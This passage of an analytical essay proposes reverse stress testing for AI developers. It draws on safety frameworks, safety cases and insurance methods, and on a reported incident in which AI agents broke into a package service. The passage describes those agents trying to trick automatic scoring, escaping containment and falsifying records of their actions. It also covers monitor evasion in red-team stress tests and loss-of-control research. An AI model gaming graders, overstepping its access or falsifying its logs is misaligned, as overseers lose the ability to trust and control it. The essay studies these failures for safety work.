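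Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked, what in training had caused the behaviour or how OpenAI planned to fix it, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. METR had called for wider investigations in July, shortly before it agreed to this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes.

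The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. A developer that considered only stolen answers might protect the answers and leave the scoring system exposed.

Some of the evidence was unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The investigators found small, obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also too long to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigation therefore had a possible common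 cause of failure, because a bias in GPT-5.6 Sol could have affected both the attack and the account of it.

It is also unclear how far the attack would have gone. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. If an unrelated process ended their runs, luck helped limit the damage, along with any safeguards that worked.

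### Whether the analysis would have found it beforehand

The tree for the Hugging Face incident was easy to draw because the reports had already identified the package service, the missing safeguards and the ignored warnings. In April, an analyst would have had to pick this top event from many others, and the package service from everything else the agents could reach. Even people who study such risks for a living did not expect it, and one of the investigators titled her account in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

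A good analyst would probably have included the service in a list of shared dependencies. It was one of the few things that agents with no internet access could still use, and asking what the barriers had in common leads to it fairly directly. But the list might have contained 100 other dependencies, most of them harmless. Nobody recorded such a list before the incident, so there is no way to know whether the service would have been near the top.

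In a fairer test, analysts would read a description of an evaluation environment as it was before an incident they had never heard of. They would rank the possible shared causes of a failure, and a judge would count how many they ranked above the real one. The test should include environments where nothing went wrong, because a method that predicts disaster everywhere would have predicted the incident too.

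Finding the cause might not have prevented the attack either. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the package service. It repaired the flaws it had found and removed a login that many agents shared, but it kept the service because the agents needed software. The agents found another flaw within days. OpenAI cut off their access to the service on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

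## A reverse stress test for an AI developer

AI developers already do some backward reasoning under other names, mostly in their safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which reached its second version in April 2026, is the closest to a reverse stress test. It starts from catastrophic outcomes. Staff and outside experts look for threat scenarios that could cause each outcome, work out which capabilities a model would need in each scenario, and design tests for those capabilities. For example, one outcome is that people with little or moderate skill obtain known biological or chemical weapons. In one scenario for this outcome, small groups become able to carry out complex laboratory work. A model could contribute if it had graduate-level scientific knowledge and could explain it to non-experts.

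Meta rates the risk each model would pose without safeguards. If the model could contribute substantially to any scenario, Meta may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out its Muse Wonder models reaching the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower.

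The backward reasoning in Meta's published framework stops at the model's capabilities. Meta tests its safeguards against simulated attackers, but the framework does not include working back from an outcome to the combinations of safeguard failures that would allow it. For the example developer, the procedure would show that the model could help the group make a weapon, but it might not reveal that an employee could give the group an account without safeguards. Meta may work backward from outcomes to safeguard failures privately, since it withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons.

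Most other frameworks start from capability thresholds, which require the developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do some dangerous task. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists policies from 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These frameworks are closer to Meta's approach than they look, because somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets its thresholds by analysing the paths through which a model could cause severe harm. But a threshold can't detect a catastrophe that requires no remarkable capability, such as one caused by many copies of an ordinary model making the same mistake at once.

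Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, a task that a reverse stress test should help with. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice. Meta has since revised its framework.

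The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A scenario can start with a cause and work forward to the harm, so a developer could meet the scenario requirement without doing a reverse stress test.

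Only one published proposal seems to apply reverse stress testing to AI agents by name. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) consider which of the methods banks use to manage risk would work for AI agents. They conclude that, for agents, reverse stress testing becomes more important and capital has no equivalent. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They write mainly for companies that use agents. No AI developer appears to have published a reverse stress test of its own safeguards.

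### Safety cases and defeaters

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and suggests that AI developers use them to decide whether to release a model. A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe, but a critic can work backward by assuming that it isn't and looking for the reason.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a test of this kind, called an alignment stress test. A red team takes the safety argument for an alignment method, picks a property the argument relies on, and searches for a situation where that property doesn't hold. For example, if the argument relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the red team would look for a task on which the model misbehaves without writing anything suspicious. According to the paper, these tests are better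 at exposing weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety, because the team may not know of an attack that would have worked.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason that an argument might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives developers a checklist of defeaters, using the claim that a model can't help with cyberattacks as its example. One item is whether the developer has considered risks beyond those that come to mind most easily. This is a good question, but a developer could tick the box without having found any such risks.

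A fault tree can make the checklist more specific. Suppose the example developer claims in its safety case that the group can't obtain the prohibited help. The tree's top event is the opposite of that claim, so each minimal cut set is a defeater, a combination of events that would make the claim false. A developer that has written a safety case therefore already has a top event and much of the evidence it needs to check the tree.

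### Scenario writers and insurers

A reverse stress test still depends on someone thinking of the failure. *Dark Speculation* proposes pairing people who write catastrophic scenarios with insurance underwriters. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The writers try to shrink the last group by producing detailed stories, including what might have prevented the harm. The underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each story, decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

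Suppose the known kinds of AI accident cost $200 million a year on average. The writers describe a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and the underwriters give it a 0.1% chance each year. This adds $1 billion to the expected annual cost, five times as much as all the known kinds of accident combined. An estimate based only on past accidents would omit this $1 billion. The new total still omits catastrophes that the writers haven't imagined.

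The proposal borrows from American terrorism insurance, where insurers have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta on a given date, with the wind from a given direction. In this example, insurers estimate the loss but not the probability, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

Detail makes the probability harder to interpret. The chance of an attack at that street corner at that hour is practically zero, but an insurer needs the chance of a similar attack in any city. The underwriters would therefore have to price a group of similar events, and somebody would have to decide which events belong in it.

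The proposed process starts with a story and works forward to a loss. A developer could reverse it by choosing the loss first, asking the writers only for stories that would lead to it, and using a fault tree to check whether the events in each story would be enough to cause it.

### Defining the failure

An AI developer could follow the British rule for banks almost clause by clause, starting with the failure point. The example developer has at least three to choose from:

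| Failure point | What the search would cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model becomes able to help make the weapon | The model's capabilities | Leaves out the safeguards |
| The group obtains the help | Failures of the safeguards, and theft | Leaves out whether an attack follows |
| An attack kills thousands of people | Everything up to the attack | Much of it is outside the developer's control |

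In the original tree, the group has a 0.003 probability of obtaining the help each year. Suppose one in 20 groups that obtained it would carry out an attack. A developer that counted only the attack as failure would report a probability of 0.00015 a year, although its safeguards would be no better. The middle definition seems best for testing safeguards, because it marks the last moment at which the developer can prevent the harm. It resembles the British definition for banks, which puts failure at the loss of confidence rather than later, when the money runs out.

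Meta makes a similar choice for loss of control. It aims to prevent two earlier failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release and to monitor it in operation, rather than trying to list every disaster an uncontrolled AI system might cause. Meta's reason is that many routes to disaster pass through the same few failures of control.

### Assuming that the remedies have been tried

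The FSA expected banks to assume that they had already tried every management action. For an AI developer, such actions include withdrawing the model, pausing training and fixing the flaw. Withdrawing the model can stop a group that is using the developer's own service, but only if somebody notices the group in time, and it has no effect on a stolen copy.

Account monitoring is one of the three safeguards, so when all three have failed, a developer can't rely on it to trigger a withdrawal. The warning would have to come from somewhere else, such as the police. If it arrived in time in half of these cases, the probability of failure by this route would fall from 0.001 to 0.0005.

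The test should include only remedies the company would really use. Meta's first framework prescribed "Stop" for models at its critical threshold. The second prescribes "Develop with Mitigations" and allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urges Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that it weakened in version 3.0 of its policy. A flexible policy may be reasonable, but a developer that hasn't committed to pausing shouldn't assume in its stress test that it would pause.

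Remedies can also fail, as OpenAI's repair of the package service did.

### Listing and ranking the routes

The developer then lists the minimal cut sets. It can use STPA to look for commands that come too late, automated searches to find conversations that defeat the safeguards, and a list of shared dependencies to find single causes that defeat several safeguards. Here are four routes for the example developer, with invented probabilities:

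| Route to the top event | Probability per year | Would withdrawing the model help? | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group reaches an internal test version without safeguards | 0.03 to 0.1 | Yes, if someone notices in time | Requests from unknown accounts |
| Refusal, filter and monitoring fail separately | 0.00003 to 0.027 | Only if the warning comes from elsewhere | Red teams defeat each safeguard more often |
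| An employee gives the group an account without safeguards | 0.001 to 0.01 | Yes, if someone notices in time | Exempt accounts that nobody approved |
| Someone steals the weights for the group | 0.0006 to 0.006 | No | Large, unexplained file transfers |

The test version comes first, because even its lowest estimate is above the highest estimate for any other route. The other three ranges overlap, so the developer has no good reason to rank those routes against each other. It could start with whichever is easiest to close, or with theft, because withdrawing the model wouldn't help after a theft.

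The FSA similarly let banks rank scenarios without assigning a probability to each. Ranges show which comparisons the evidence supports, but they are still judgements, and a developer that wanted to neglect the test version could give it a wider range.

### Setting early warning signs

Each route needs a measurable warning sign, a threshold for action, and a named person who must act when it is reached. Naming someone matters because an alert is useless if nobody acts on it, as happened at OpenAI before the break-in.

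Meta uses simple tests to decide when a model needs harder ones. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates its risk from these kinds of cyberattack as moderate or lower. If it does better in any category, Meta tests it on more realistic attacks. These tests can show that a model is becoming more dangerous, but they can't detect that an employee has created an account without safeguards.

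There is some evidence that simple tests can predict failures in more complicated situations. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models 29 tests of harmful motives, dangerous capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the scores for the three factors, on the theory that loss of control requires all of them. They then put the models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful goal and a second AI model monitoring it didn't notice.

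The correlation between a model's combined score and its average failure rate was 0.84. With only 13 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that is probably too narrow because five of the models come from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. The correlation fell to 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios, so the score is less useful for predicting a particular kind of failure. The simulations also combined the same factors that the tests measured, and a real failure might depend on something that neither included.

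### Fixing a route or accepting it

A bank compares its risk of failure with its risk appetite, but AI developers rarely say how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers below 25% on this point, because their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI was more specific, defining a catastrophic misuse event by its expected deaths and economic damage. This helps define the failure point, but the board also needs to decide what probability of such an event it will accept.

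A precise standard can still be hard to interpret. For example, Meta sets minimum scores for a test of whether a model refuses questions that could help someone develop biological weapons. At least 80% of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe, falling to 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe responses 60% of the time under attack. Meta says it may raise the minimum for riskier models. A reverse stress test would examine what else has to fail before one of those unsafe responses contributes to a catastrophe.

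Once the developer has a tolerance, it can fix a route to the failure or record why it accepts that route. If it closed off the test version, for example, it would recalculate the total and decide whether to deal with theft next.

### Who signs and who checks

The British rule requires approval from the board or senior management. Under Meta's framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model, and the chief AI officer supervises the director. The board oversees compliance more generally. The people who make safety decisions therefore understand the models, but one of them also leads AI development.

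A recent dispute shows why an outsider should check the decision. *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*, in The Indian Express, cites three unnamed people who said Meta's chief executive declared its Muse agent ready for release despite the risks because he feared losing ground to a competitor. In an earlier test, the agent had changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from the competitor had driven the release and said the company had delayed Muse for several months to get it right. An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether the decision was reasonable. The reported problems were far less serious than a catastrophe.

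Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and use external evaluators. For a reverse stress test, the evaluator should see the whole list of routes to the failure, including those the developer dismissed as implausible. The FSA did not require banks to record such routes.

### Capital, losses and history

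A common objection to adapting banks' reverse stress tests for AI developers is that developers have no equivalent of capital. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons. First, a bank measures both its capital and its losses in money, but an AI agent might leak medical records, lose money and break the law, and there is no agreed way to add up these harms. Second, a bank can use the same capital to absorb any loss, but an AI developer can't use its ability to undo payments to contain a leak of records. Third, a later profit can make up for a financial loss, but nobody can take back leaked records.

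They propose choosing a combination of controls instead of an amount of capital. They prove that no amount of detection or repair is enough for irreversible harm, so the company has to prevent the harmful action. The proof assumes that human review can't intercept the action. Help Net Security reports that Meta recommends having a person confirm irreversible actions in advance. If people did this reliably, review would be a form of prevention.

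An AI developer has nothing like a bank's capital to absorb losses in general. This matters less for a reverse stress test than for other banking methods, because the British test was meant to find weaknesses, not to set capital requirements. But missing a route to failure is more dangerous for an AI developer than for a bank, whose capital would still absorb some of the loss.

Developers also lack an agreed model for estimating the loss an event would cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects unresolved questions, including points on which AI practice conflicts with established risk management, without proposing specific solutions. A developer can avoid part of this problem by running a separate test for each top event, because it can look for routes to a biological attack and to a loss of control without knowing which is worse. It still needs some way to compare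 these events when deciding how to divide its budget, and a reverse stress test doesn't supply one.

The shortage of past catastrophes is harder to overcome, but developers can learn more from near misses. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) suggests taking a real event and asking how it could have turned out worse, a technique used in the study of earthquakes and terrorism. For the Hugging Face incident, developers might ask what would have happened if the agents had not stopped on 12 July. This can reveal new routes to failure, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

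### Secrecy and convenient failures

A published list of routes to failure could guide attackers. Banks give their results to the supervisor rather than the public. An AI developer could likewise show the full list to an evaluator and publish only the failure points, the number of routes and how many it has closed. The evaluator's copy would need strong protection, and the public would have to trust the evaluator, but the need for secrecy doesn't seem a good reason to skip the test.

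Stopping a developer from choosing convenient failures is harder. Meta includes a catastrophe in its framework only if it can define a scenario to simulate, the harm could not happen on the same terms without general-purpose AI, and the effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Other developers make similar choices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as especially valuable for harms that could be instantaneous or irreversible in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

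These limits keep the work manageable, but they favour dangers that developers already know how to test. Meta puts the gradual loss of people's ability to oversee AI and the escape of AI systems from containment on a separate list for further research, and neither can yet trigger the framework's thresholds. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a failure of containment, so Meta has reason to move escape from containment to the main list.

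A supervisor could choose some of the failures, as the ECB did for banks. The four risks in the EU's code are a start, but each is broad enough for a developer to pick a mild version. "Loss of control" could mean a brief failure to monitor one model or a permanent inability to shut down thousands of copies. This objection remains valid until someone with authority defines the failure point more precisely.

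### Losses that fall on other people

Because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, a developer may have too little reason to prevent one. But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg argues that companies are more careful because they would face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm.

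This is true up to a point, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $5 trillion. Closing one route to the catastrophe would cost the developer $1 billion a year and lower the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The world's expected loss would fall by $5 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss would fall by at most $0.5 billion. The developer would therefore lose money by making a fix that is well worth its cost to the world.

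Liability may be even weaker in practice. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or establish who is liable. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but only up to $1 million per violation.

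The best reply is that bank failures also hurt other people, which is why supervisors require stress tests. The PRA can make a bank act on its results, but an AI developer that tests itself voluntarily can ignore what it finds. The objection therefore supports giving someone outside the company the power to demand changes, but it doesn't count against running the test.

### What a trial would have to show

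A developer could try the method on one system before anyone made it compulsory. Two teams would receive the same description of the system and the same failure point, then independently list routes to that failure. A third team would spend the same number of hours on ordinary red teaming. Evaluators would then test the proposed routes with harmless substitutes for the dangerous information, and check which working routes the developer's existing evaluations had missed.

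Suppose one reverse stress testing team finds 20 working routes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, so together they have found 25. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population. If the teams' findings are independent and every route is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, which leaves about five undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some routes are harder to find than others and both teams are likely to miss the same ones. Similarly, the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same tests.

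The overlap also helps show whether the method depends too much on who uses it. If the teams had only one route in common, a developer that hired a single team would probably miss most of the dangers. A large overlap doesn't prove the method is reliable, though, because both teams might be listing only obvious routes.

The most important number is how many working routes were new to the developer. If the existing evaluations had covered 18 of the 25, the method would have found seven new ones. That would be a good result if the red team had found two new routes in the same time, and a poor one if it had found ten. The developer should publish the counts either way, and should define success before the trial so that it can't claim success just because the method produced a long list.
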